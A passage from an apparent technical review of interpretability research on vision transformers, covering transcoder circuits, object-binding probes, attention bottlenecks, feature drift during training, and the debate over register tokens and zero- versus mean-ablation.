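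The third choice is how to name features. Ding and colleagues measure how strongly each feature correlates with each concrete label over many icons, then exclude any label that the language model did not mark as present in the given icon. A feature for both red things and circles is therefore called "red" in an icon without circles. This keeps the labels plausible, but a "flame" feature that is wrongly active on an icon without a flame will get some other name. An auditor could then miss the kind of error that the circuit should expose.

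The restriction also affects two of the results. Labels for an "angry" icon come from things seen in "angry" icons, so many will relate to anger whether or not the circuit is right. A random label from the same icon would be a stronger control than the wrong target. A feature can count as textual only if the language model marked text in the icon, which helps to separate the text route from the others. This can't explain the whole difference, because DINOv2 showed much less of the text route on the same icons.

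### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for each layer, a property that stays relevant through several layers may need a feature in every one of them. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature contribute to the reconstruction of every later MLP block as well as its own:

ŷⱼ = Σ zᵢ W(i → j), over all layers i ≤ j

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP models with two patch sizes, using three datasets. The reconstructions explained 85% to 95% of the variance in the original outputs and had an average cosine similarity to them of 0.92 to 0.97. The table shows the accuracy of the model that uses 32-pixel patches after transcoders with 128 active features per token replaced all 12 of its MLP blocks.

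| Dataset | Original model | Cross-layer, CLS token only | Cross-layer, all tokens | Per-layer, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.74% | 51.12% | 53.89% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.36% | 39.12% | 39.54% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.86% | 68.90% | 70.10% |

Replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders at the CLS token alone did not reduce accuracy, but this may be an easy test because the blocks' direct contributions matter little to CLIP's accuracy. Replacing the blocks at all tokens reduced accuracy by up to 11.5 points, as errors in the patch vectors built up from layer to layer. Cross-layer transcoders did slightly worse than per-layer ones here, so their advantage is splitting each output into contributions from different depths.

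In this split, most of each patch output came from features of the same layer, while the CLS output drew on features from many layers. To test the scores, Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring layer's contribution to the last MLP output. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four layers gave 80.56%. They conclude that a few layers dominate the final representation. The results on the other datasets support this less clearly. On COCO, removing the top layer lowered accuracy by only 0.28 points, and on CIFAR-100, keeping four layers gave hardly better accuracy than removing one.

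### Using circuits to find and remove background cues

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Visual Mind*, present ViSAE, a toolbox that traces circuits between SAE features by intervening on them instead of using gradients. For example, to measure what the "lights" feature contributes, it sets that feature to zero, decodes the result, runs the next transformer block, and records which features become weaker, such as "school" or "bus". The SAEs are trained on a purpose-built set of 64,000 images, and their features are named from a list of 16,000 concepts ranging from colours and edges to objects and actions.

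In one example, CLIP classified a waterbird on land as a landbird with 54% confidence. Raising the features "tree" and "rock" from about 2.5 to 5 increased its confidence to 94%. Setting both to zero changed the answer to waterbird, with 89% confidence. Li and colleagues report that editing concepts on the Waterbirds dataset improved accuracy for the worst group, waterbirds on land, by 48.2% and outperformed existing methods by 23.8%.

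Three of the four researchers later moved to cross-layer transcoders. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) built a global circuit from the dot products of decoder and encoder vectors. Since two features can have a large dot product but never occur together, the researchers multiplied each dot product by how often both features were active at once. They tested the result by mean-ablating the ten features with the strongest links in the circuits of 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, compared with 48% when they chose features by dot product alone and 50% by co-activation alone. Ablating random features raised accuracy to 66%.

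Researchers can also use a global circuit to find possible misleading cues that nobody has listed in advance. Chen and colleagues looked for features that are strongly linked to a class but rarely active on images of it. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had identified with human help. A person still has to look at the images to name the features.

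For Waterbirds, the ViSAE study traced one circuit on images with land backgrounds and another on images with water backgrounds, then ablated the features that appeared in only one of them. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Both groups have land backgrounds, so the results don't show how the edit affects accuracy on water backgrounds. Ablating random highly active features instead lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%, and using an SAE with the same selection rule raised it only to 53%. The choice of features to edit therefore probably matters as much as the type of dictionary.

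### Circuits of a substitute model

All of these circuits describe a substitute for the original network. If y is the true output of an MLP block and ŷ the transcoder's reconstruction, then

y = ŷ + ε

and the named features account only for ŷ. Even a small error can matter. Suppose y is (10, 1), ŷ is (10, 0), and a later layer reads only the second number. The reconstruction captures 99% of the squared length and nothing that the later layer uses.

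The residual replacement model makes the SAE's error visible by treating it as a node. Its circuit for a feature that responds to the left side of an object includes the error from layer 2, so something the SAE missed contributes to the result, but nobody can say what it represents. In the icon study, replacing all of CLIP's MLP blocks with transcoders lowered accuracy only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but it changed the model's first answer for 9.8% of the icons.

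A cross-layer transcoder can also match the original network's output while computing it differently. Its layer 2 features can contribute directly to the output of layer 11, whereas the original MLP block in layer 11 takes as input only the vector that reaches that layer. A good reconstruction shows that features from layer 2 help to predict the output, but the original network may have computed the relevant part much later.

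Interventions on the original network are less open to this objection. If ablating "graffiti" makes a ViT less likely to misclassify graffiti as freight cars, that direction affects the ViT's output, regardless of what the SAE missed elsewhere. But this doesn't confirm the edges leading into the feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tests edges by ablating a circuit's features in one layer and measuring how much its features in later layers weaken. The circuits scored 54% to 55%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits, a much narrower gap than for faithfulness.

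Transcoders also do not replace attention, a limitation that both studies of cross-layer transcoders report. A transcoder circuit can include features for "flame" and "angry", but a circuit of attention heads is needed to show which head moved information about the flame from its patches to the CLS token.

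## Controlled tasks, altered architectures and training runs

Nobody knows beforehand what the right circuit for "zebra" or "anger" looks like, so researchers can't check the circuits they find against a known answer. Some studies reduce this problem by using tasks whose steps are easy to write down. Others alter the network so that there is less to trace, or compare copies of it saved during training.

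### Judging whether two objects match

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained ViTs to judge whether two objects are the same. In the simpler task, discrimination, each image shows two objects on a white background. Each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the two count as the same only if both properties match. The harder task, relational match-to-sample, uses two pairs of objects. The answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, so a network has to judge each pair and then compare the judgements. Every object fits inside one 32-pixel patch or a block of four smaller ones, so the researchers know which tokens hold it.

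They fine-tuned five pretrained models and trained one from random weights on 6,400 images per task. One of the five is a masked autoencoder (MAE), trained to fill in hidden patches. The last column shows the discrimination models' accuracy on rendered 3D scenes of objects on a table, with no further training. Guessing gives 50%.

| Pretraining | Pretraining images | Discrimination | Match-to-sample | Rendered scenes |
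|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| Supervised | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | – | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

In CLIP, each object's tokens attend strongly to one another in the first six of the 12 layers. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaks near the middle of the network, and in the match-to-sample task, attention between the two pairs peaks later. Lepori and colleagues call the early layers the perceptual stage and the later layers the relational stage, and they used three interventions to find out what each stage does.

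The first intervention uses distributed alignment search to swap a single property. The method learns a rotation of the residual stream and picks out the rotated coordinates that seem to hold, say, colour. Suppose a picture shows a red circle and a blue circle. Copying those coordinates from a red object in another picture into the blue circle should change the answer from "different" to "same". The swaps worked for colour and shape in CLIP's early layers, but from layer 5 onwards (counting from 0) they did no better than chance. Because the method searches for coordinates that make the swap succeed, it may find some that the network doesn't normally use for colour. The researchers report a control experiment that supports their interpretation.

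The second intervention gave both objects colours or shapes that the network had never encountered. The comparison still worked well for sums of two familiar vectors and less well for blends of them, and it failed for random vectors. The network can therefore compare objects it hasn't memorised, but only when their vectors resemble familiar ones.

The third intervention targets the intermediate judgements in match-to-sample. A linear probe can read from a pair's tokens whether the pair matches, and its accuracy stays high from layer 5 to the end. Adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 reliably flipped the final answer, but adding it in deeper layers did not. The judgement therefore remains readable in deeper layers after the network has stopped relying on it at those tokens. As a control, adding the "same" direction to pairs that already matched had little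 effect. A random direction of the same length would have been a stricter control.

They also tried to induce the two stages in untrained networks by adding two loss terms. One pushes shape and colour into separate halves of each vector, and the other rewards attention within objects in early layers and between objects in later ones. The training pictures showed each shape in only two colours. Either term alone raised discrimination accuracy from 76.5% to about 94%. Match-to-sample needed both terms, which together raised accuracy from 50.1% to 94.1%; on new combinations of shape and colour, it rose to 77.4%. This is better evidence that the stages help than a correlation across six models that differ in many ways. But the stages aren't the only solution, since the MAE and DINO models mix local and global attention throughout and still score 98.0% and 95.6% on discrimination.

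### Which patches belong to one object

Clean shapes that fit the patch grid spare the network a step it would need in a photograph, namely working out which patches belong together. Cognitive scientists call this object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes on pairs of patch vectors, x and y, to predict whether both patches show the same object. Their best probe has the form

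score = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe multiplies the two vectors because a probe that only adds them can't detect a match. Suppose patches of one object have the value +1 and patches of another have −1. Sums for same-object pairs are 2 or −2, with the different-object pairs at 0 between them, so no single threshold separates the two kinds. The products are +1 for same-object pairs and −1 for the others.

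On ADE20K, a set of annotated scenes, the probe scored 90.2% when applied about three-quarters of the way through DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%. In a test picture of three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers separated the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped the cars together.

Li and colleagues then took the part of each patch vector that the probe uses, shuffled it among the patches of an image, and retrained a segmentation head on the result. The overlap between predicted and true object masks fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINO's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Their results table doesn't compare this with shuffling an equally large random part of the vectors, so some of the damage may come from shuffling itself. Replacing each patch's part with the average for its object raised the overlap to 37.0%, but computing those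 averages required the true masks, which the segmentation head is meant to predict. Li and colleagues also claim that the binding signal guides attention. Their evidence is a correlation between the two of 0.16 to 0.20 in middle layers, which could also arise if similar patches both attend to each other and tend to belong to one object. They acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

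Two random patches of the same object are often close together, so a probe can do well without ever joining distant parts. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a single-author preprint, measured how the probability of joining two patches of one object depends on the distance d between them. The curve fits

P = a · exp(−d/λ) + c

On COCO photographs, with the newer model DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. On ADE20K, accuracy for same-object pairs was 97.5% on objects covering two to four patches and 61.6% on objects covering 64 or more. Singal argues that closeness alone can't explain the floor c, which is about 0.43 on COCO. That number is informative only when compared with how often the probe joins patches of different objects at the same distance.

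The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two of different classes. For a plain similarity measure, the gap was only 4.8 to 6.0 points. The signal therefore partly reflects class, which fits the behaviour of the later layers on the red cars.

### Following a contour from patch to patch

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) asked which visual cues produce the binding signal. They drew pairs of identical blobs 5 to 12 pixels apart, so colour and shape could not distinguish them and closeness was a weak cue. They then broke up the outlines by rotating each patch or shuffling the patches within each object's area. If binding relies on continuous outlines, the probe should do worse on the scrambled pictures.

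The table shows their results beside those of Li and colleagues for natural scenes. The natural-scene results come from Base-size DINOv2 and Large versions of the other models, while all the blob results come from Base-size models. Always giving the more common answer scores 72.6% on the scenes and 50.1% on the blobs.

| Pretraining | Natural scenes | Whole blobs | Scrambled blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
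| DINOv2 | 87.5% | 98.7% | 87.2% |
| Supervised | 84.2% | 95.5% | 84.7% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 91.3% | 81.3% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

Scrambling lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points in these models but left most of it intact, so continuity is one cue among several. Part of the drop may come from the probe's training, which seems to have used only whole blobs. Probes usually do worse on kinds of pictures they weren't trained on.

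MAE is the weakest model on natural scenes and the strongest on blobs. It is trained to fill in hidden patches, and following a border from one patch to the next helps with that, which may explain its success on blobs. Borders help less in real scenes, where the parts of one object can differ in colour and texture. A high score on one test is therefore weak evidence of a high score on the other, although both papers call the ability object binding.

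To find heads that respond to continuity, Tartaglini and Lepori slid one patch of a blob's outline in and out of line with its neighbours. They scored each head by dividing the neighbours' attention to this patch by their attention to a rotated copy, which has the same pixels but breaks the curve. The heads with high scores were mostly in the first four layers. Scores on blobs, open curves and ImageNet objects had an average correlation of 0.66.

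They then mean-ablated the five highest-scoring heads below each probed layer. In at least one layer of each model, this typically weakened binding on whole objects, relative to scrambled ones, more than ablating random heads from the same layers did. Picking the best layer in each model makes a positive result more likely, and the paper calls the ablations "somewhat preliminary".

### Limiting what attention can send

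Murphy altered the architecture so that one can measure how much information attention carries. Before a head's output reaches the residual stream, it has to pass through a noisy channel, known as an information bottleneck. An encoder turns the output into a short list of means μ and standard deviations σ. The network draws a random number from each of these distributions, and a decoder turns the numbers back into an update. Each number costs

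KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the channel sends pure noise and costs nothing. Shifting μ to 1 costs 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and narrowing σ to 0.1 while μ stays at 0 costs about 1.8. Training minimises

loss = classification loss + β · (total KL over all heads and patches)

so a larger β makes communication more expensive. Murphy trained a separate ViT-Tiny, with 12 blocks of three heads, for each value of β. These models have no CLS token in the final step and classify from the average of all patch vectors, so they still work when no information passes between patches.

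On ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 classes, a ViT with no attention at all reached 69.2%, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary one, so attention adds only nine points on this dataset. Much of that gain required little information. Sending about one nat for every ten patches added one or two points, and one nat per patch added roughly two more. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the information sent. Even with β = 0, the model stayed about a point below the ordinary ViT, so the channel itself slightly reduces accuracy.

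All 36 heads sent messages at β = 0.01, 14 did at β = 1, four at β = 4 and only one, in the last block, at β = 10. The single head at β = 10 seemed to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. To check this, Murphy took 1,024 patches and pasted copies of each elsewhere in its image. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64, while a head from the β = 4 model showed no consistent shift. Three networks with different random starting weights all developed a head like the one at β = 10.

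Repetition comes "first" in the sense that it is the message most worth sending when communication is tightly restricted. An ordinary ViT may not learn it first in training or compute it in its first layers. Murphy looked for related heads in less restricted models using a similarity measure that requires a noisy channel, so the measure can't be applied to an ordinary ViT.

### The search for induction heads

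A head that responds to repetition resembles the induction heads of language models, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, an induction head at the second "Mary" attends to "Smith", the token after the first "Mary", and makes "Smith" more likely as the next word. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that has already added information to "Smith" about the token before it, "Mary". The mechanism therefore combines two operations, finding a match and copying the token that followed it.

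Murphy's head performs at most the first. It attends to the copies of a patch, not to their neighbours, and Murphy doesn't call it an induction head. The heads that compare objects in Lepori and colleagues' study aren't induction heads by this definition either, since the task doesn't involve copying a neighbour. Whether a ViT contains a real counterpart appears to be an open question.

As Joseph noted, the definition of an induction head also needs to change for images. Training a classifier does little to encourage it to predict a missing neighbouring patch, but a masked autoencoder (MAE) is trained to do this. One could show an MAE an image in which the same pair of adjacent patches appears twice, mask one of the four patches, and look for a head that attends to the masked patch's copy. If ablating that head damaged the reconstruction only when the copy was present, that would be fairly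 strong evidence for a visual induction head.

### Concepts across layers and across training

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) studied which concepts appear at each depth in fully trained models. They labelled the 768 outputs of each MLP block in four ViTs with CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to find the word that best fits the images that most activate a unit. Colours were the main category in the first layer and almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones.

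Early layers also had fewer distinct labels, with under 100 each compared with around twice as many in late layers. In the first layer of the supervised model, 19 units had the label "green". Training affected the categories somewhat. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled units stood for activities, perhaps because captions often mention them. Fine-tuning on birds or blood cells reduced the number of distinct concepts in late layers.

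The order agrees with Ghiasi and colleagues' feature visualisations, but the labels cover less than half of the units. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only units that scored above their layer's average, so every layer has a similar number of labelled units by design, and the figures can't be used to judge whether some layers are easier to interpret. The units are also residual-stream coordinates, so a single label may mean little, but a clear trend across labels is still informative about the layer as a whole.

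The paper sometimes describes early layers as learning simple concepts "initially", but it doesn't examine how features change during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained a ViT-Tiny on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) and trained sparse autoencoders on each layer's CLS vectors at many points during training. To follow a feature, they recorded how strongly it responded to each of 50,000 images and searched other layers and epochs for a feature whose responses ranked the images similarly.

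They then calculated the feature's average layer, weighted by similarity, near the start and end of its active period:

drift = average layer at the end − average layer at the start

A feature that is equally detectable in layers 6 and 7 at first, and in layers 4 and 5 later, has a drift of 4.5 − 6.5 = −2. Features drifted towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones, mainly early in training, and this earlier drift averaged about −2.5 layers where it was strongest. No more than about 4% of features moved deeper at any point. Of the features the researchers classified, 70 of 825 were specific to one class at epoch 1, compared with 461 of 1,406 at epoch 300.

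Features therefore become more class-specific with both depth and training time, but the order in which they appear across layers differs from the order in which they appear during training. A feature that ends up in an early layer may have been readable first in a deeper one. Järve and colleagues also found that deeper layers settled earlier and more firmly than shallow ones, the opposite of what one would expect if a network learned from the bottom up.

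The training recipe might contribute to this result because it reduces the learning rate by a factor of 0.75 from layer to layer. This technique usually gives the last layer the highest rate, so the first of 12 layers would learn at about 4% of that rate and would probably settle later. The choice of token may also matter, because the early CLS vector varies little between images, and patch vectors might give a different picture of the shallow layers. The method also assigns a path to a feature even if its best match elsewhere is weak, because it sets the threshold for a match at half of that best score. The study used one supervised training run per dataset.

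### From small or synthetic settings to large models

Lepori and colleagues tested transfer directly with rendered scenes. CLIP kept most of its accuracy on them, and its attention peaked in the same layers as on the simple shapes. DINOv2 also showed two stages (though less clearly), but it did no better than guessing. A familiar attention pattern in a new setting is therefore weak evidence that the computation still works there. Both models had been fine-tuned on the task for 200 epochs, so some of the mechanisms may come from fine-tuning and be absent from the publicly released models.

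A head's continuity score on objects in ImageNet photographs correlates with its score on blobs, but the ablations used only blobs and curves. Photographs also provide colour, texture and class cues, and Tartaglini and Lepori leave open how much continuity contributes when those are available.

Model size raises a similar problem for the two studies of ViT-Tiny. Murphy acknowledges a wide gap between networks with a handful of active heads and those that approach an ordinary ViT's accuracy. Järve and colleagues argue that their findings should generalise to larger models, citing earlier work in which ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base scored as similar on the measure CKA. But they track individual features because CKA can't show whether two networks contain the same ones. Repeating the experiment on a ViT-Base would take more compute but would test the claim directly.

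## High-norm and register tokens, where ablation methods disagree

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) compared DINOv2 models of six sizes and found that only the three largest had a few patch vectors about ten times as long as the rest. Researchers have since studied these vectors with probes, retraining, edits to neurons and ablation, but the ablation results conflict on what the model needs from them.

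### Background patches with very long vectors

A vector's norm is its length. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a final norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens, or outliers, separated from the others around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after the first third of training. The CLS token attends to them strongly, so its attention map shows bright spots on plain background instead of tracing the object.

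Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first layer and found that outliers tend to form where a patch looks much like its surroundings. They then trained linear probes on single tokens to see what outliers hold:

| Probe | Ordinary patch | Outlier | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
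| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Species of bird | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

A patch of empty sky doesn't show the type of aircraft, so that information must have come from elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. The probe results support the claim about storage but don't test whether the model later retrieves the information.

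Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the probes and confirmed the pattern for the largest DINOv2. They also found outliers in much smaller CLIP and supervised models, though not in the small and base sizes of DINOv2. The pattern was different in Swin and PVT, which process an image at several resolutions. In PVT, for instance, the probes identified the class less accurately from outliers than from ordinary patches.

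They also found attention artefacts in DINOv2-Large on patches whose final norm was normal, and concluded that artefacts and high norms are separate phenomena. They measured norms at the last layer, which may partly explain this finding. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, had already found that the largest patch norm in DINOv2-Large drops there, which makes outliers hard to tell from other patches.

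### Trained register tokens

To remove the high-norm outliers, Darcet and colleagues gave the model extra tokens called registers. A register is a learned vector added to the sequence after patch embedding, like the CLS token, but the model discards it at the end. When they trained DINOv2, a CLIP model and a supervised ViT with four registers each, the outliers disappeared from the patches. In DINOv2, the high norms moved entirely into the registers. A probe on a single register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for a probe on an outlier in the matching model without registers.

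Adding registers helped most with LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features. On one set of photographs, its success rate with DINOv2 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. With CLIP, LOST did slightly worse, falling from 38.8% to 37.1%. Scores on ordinary tasks changed little.

This experiment shows that a model will use spare tokens if it is trained with them, but not how the long vectors arise. It also requires training a model from scratch.

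### Register neurons

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of high-norm patches inside trained models. In a CLIP ViT-B/16, they measured the largest patch norm after every attention and MLP block. It jumped after the MLP block of layer 6, and the CLS token began to attend strongly to the high-norm patches just afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP block were consistently very active on these patches.

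To find such neurons automatically, they record where outliers form in many images, average each earlier neuron's activation at those positions, and keep the neurons with the highest averages. They call these register neurons, and keep ten in CLIP and 45 in DINOv2-Large. To move an outlier, they copy each register neuron's highest activation to a chosen token and set that neuron to zero at every other token.

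The chosen patch then became the outlier, and the other patches lost their high norms. Editing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, even with the register neurons' large activations copied into them. These results are strong causal evidence about where outliers form, though Jiang and colleagues did not study whether attention or position embeddings also contribute.

The chosen token can also be a vector of zeros appended to the input. This "test-time register" receives the outliers and needs no training. With DINOv2-Large, this raised LOST's success rate from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers. A probe on the test-time register reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a probe on an original outlier.

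They also used a text detector to find misleading words in photographs, then moved outliers onto those words. This reduced the success rate of typographic attacks on CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as low as painting over the words did (7.6%). The result supports the probe finding that a token loses its local content when it becomes an outlier.

An appendix contains an experiment that bears more directly on what the model needs. Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, with no replacement, lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Jiang and colleagues then gave every attention head one extra key k′ and value v′, each averaged over 1,000 images:

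head output = softmax(q [K, k′]ᵀ / √d) [V, v′]

Accuracy returned to 71.3%. Since k′ and v′ are the same for every image, they can't contain information about the current one. The model needed something in that role, but this task didn't require the global information that the probes had found there.

### Four ways to replace a register

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, made a similar comparison on DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, each trained with four registers. After every block, they replaced all four registers with zeros, the average for that layer over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, or the registers of other images in the batch.

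The table gives their results for the small models, with one column for each replacement. Correspondence means matching points between two images by their patch vectors. The last two rows give the cosine similarity between each patch vector and its value in the unmodified model.

| Measure | Unmodified | Zeros | Average | Noise | Other images' registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, DINOv2 | 67.3% | 48.4% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
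| Classification, DINOv3 | 62.0% | 25.4% | 62.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Correspondence, DINOv2 | 69.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| Correspondence, DINOv3 | 78.9% | 57.8% | 78.8% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| Segmentation, DINOv2 | 71.3% | 61.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 71.2% |
| Segmentation, DINOv3 | 78.5% | 47.6% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Patch similarity, DINOv2 | 1.000 | 0.605 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
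| Patch similarity, DINOv3 | 1.000 | 0.584 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Three of the four replacements changed no score by more than a point. Testing only the fourth, zeros, would suggest that DINOv3 depends heavily on what its registers hold. In the base-size models, zeros also lowered classification accuracy sharply, from 74.5% to 55.2% in DINOv2 and from 73.3% to 36.8% in DINOv3, while the other replacements changed scores by at most 0.8 points on every task.

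### Why zeros do more damage

Replacing a register with zeros or with an average erases the same information about the current image, so the gap between 25.4% and 62.1% must come from the replacement vectors.

Layer normalisation helps to explain the difference. Before each attention block, it centres and rescales a vector, multiplies it by learned weights and adds a learned bias β. A vector of zeros has nothing to rescale, so

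LayerNorm(0) = β

All four registers then enter the block as the same vector, so they share a key and value that may not resemble those of any real register. The average roughly preserves each register's typical key and value.

A wrong key also affects the other tokens, because attention weights sum to one. Suppose the CLS token attends to one register and two patches, with scores of 2, 0 and 0. The softmax gives the register a weight of 0.79 and each patch 0.11. If zeroing the register lowers its score to 0, all three weights become 0.33, so each patch counts about three times as much. The next layer receives this altered mixture, and the error can grow in later layers.

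Parodi and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In the last layer of the small models, 17.9% of the CLS token's attention goes to registers in DINOv2 and 29.1% in DINOv3. They also compared attention patterns with and without each replacement, using a divergence that is zero when the patterns match. For DINOv3, the divergence was 0.177 with zeros and 0.001 with averages, and with zeros it grew from layer to layer. Zeroing four random patches lowered the small models' accuracy by at most one point, so zeros aren't equally harmful at every position.

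The three harmless replacements are less independent than they seem, because each keeps the registers' average vector. If registers hardly vary between images, swapping them changes almost nothing. Patch similarities of 0.998 and 0.999 suggest that DINOv3's registers may hardly vary, or that the variation may barely affect its patches. Measuring how much the registers vary would distinguish these explanations. Similarly, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that in language models, tokens with extreme activations have nearly constant vectors, which act like extra model parameters.

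### A conflicting result on the same model

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, used the same small DINOv2 with registers and came to a different conclusion. They trained SAEs on register tokens and on outliers from layer 8, and found that register features represented objects and other high-level concepts, while outlier features represented texture and background. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity of the model's representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features in the model without registers.

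Removing the five *least* active register features had almost the same effect (47.05%). The SAEs allow only six active features per token. If "least active" refers to those six, the most active and least active sets share four features. If it includes inactive features, removing them changes nothing, and the drop must come from replacing the real vector with the SAE's reconstruction. That reconstruction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the original, and the paper doesn't mention adding the reconstruction error back. In either case, the result doesn't support the claim that the concepts in the top features matter most.

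The comparison with outliers is also a problem because the 0.31% may describe ordinary patches. Varma and colleagues define outliers as the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms, and any model has such patches. Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues both found that the small DINOv2 has no real outliers.

Varma and colleagues' mean ablation is harder to reconcile with Parodi and colleagues' results. Replacing one register with a mean reduced similarity by about 0.01, but replacing a second reduced it by about 0.50. Parodi and colleagues replaced all four and lost only 0.04. The results may differ because the two groups computed the mean differently. For example, a single average over all four registers could be a vector that none of them ever has. Varma and colleagues don't specify how they computed theirs. Since the model is public, running both procedures on it would easily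 settle the matter.

### What registers seem to do

The best-supported account is that registers give attention heads a suitable target for attention, and that the information they hold about the current image is often unnecessary. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes two ways this could work in the largest DINOv2. Most registers that attract a lot of attention have small value vectors, so a head that attends to them adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A smaller group sends nearly the same update to every token. A register replaced by its average across images could still serve either function.

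Probing showed that registers contain global information, but it seems to duplicate what is available elsewhere. When Baxevanakis and colleagues added the registers to a classifier that already used the CLS token and the average patch, accuracy for the base-size DINOv2 went from 85.07% to 84.92%.

The evidence that these tokens don't need image-specific content comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Parodi and colleagues tested only small and base sizes, and DINOv2 has no outliers at those sizes for registers to replace. Jiang and colleagues' CLIP model does have outliers, but the constant key and value were tested only on classification. All these tests used frozen models.

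A model can be designed to rely on register content. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds registers to each input image, uses them to exchange information between images, and reuses them in later tasks. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) uses test-time registers to guide an image generator. Replacing the registers with averages in such systems would probably harm performance substantially.

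### Zero-ablation results that need rechecking

Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers protect patch vectors from depending on the CLS token, because zeroing that token lowers segmentation from 70.8% to 33.7% in the small DINOv2 without registers, but only from 71.3% to 70.7% with them. They report replacing the CLS token with its mean only for classification, where accuracy is 0.1%. That result is guaranteed, since the classifier then receives the same vector for every image. Measuring segmentation after mean replacement would show whether the patches need the CLS token's content or only a plausible vector in its place. Their finding that classification comes to depend on registers only in the last two layers is also based on zeroing.

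The same question applies to the registers that send a shared update in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. Zeroing their values changed the patch vectors substantially, which shows that the update matters but does not show that it differs between images.

Darcet and colleagues' conclusions are less exposed, because they rest on probes and on training models with and without registers.

Outside research on registers, Vilas and colleagues set all attention between patches to zero and found almost no trace of the correct class left in the patch tokens. Some of that loss may come from giving the later layers vectors unlike those they were trained on, and replacing the attention output with its average would test this. Anani and colleagues set every channel outside a circuit to zero, which could affect both the circuit's accuracy and which channels seem necessary. Hufe and colleagues zeroed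 attention heads at the CLS token to stop CLIP from reading text. Accuracy on ordinary images barely fell, so general damage is unlikely to explain their main result, but it could account for part of the fall in word recognition.

Setting a single SAE feature to zero is a milder intervention, because most features are already zero on most images. This objection therefore applies less to Stevens and colleagues' edits to bird features, especially since they added the reconstruction error back.

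## How reading lists, workshops and surveys choose what to include

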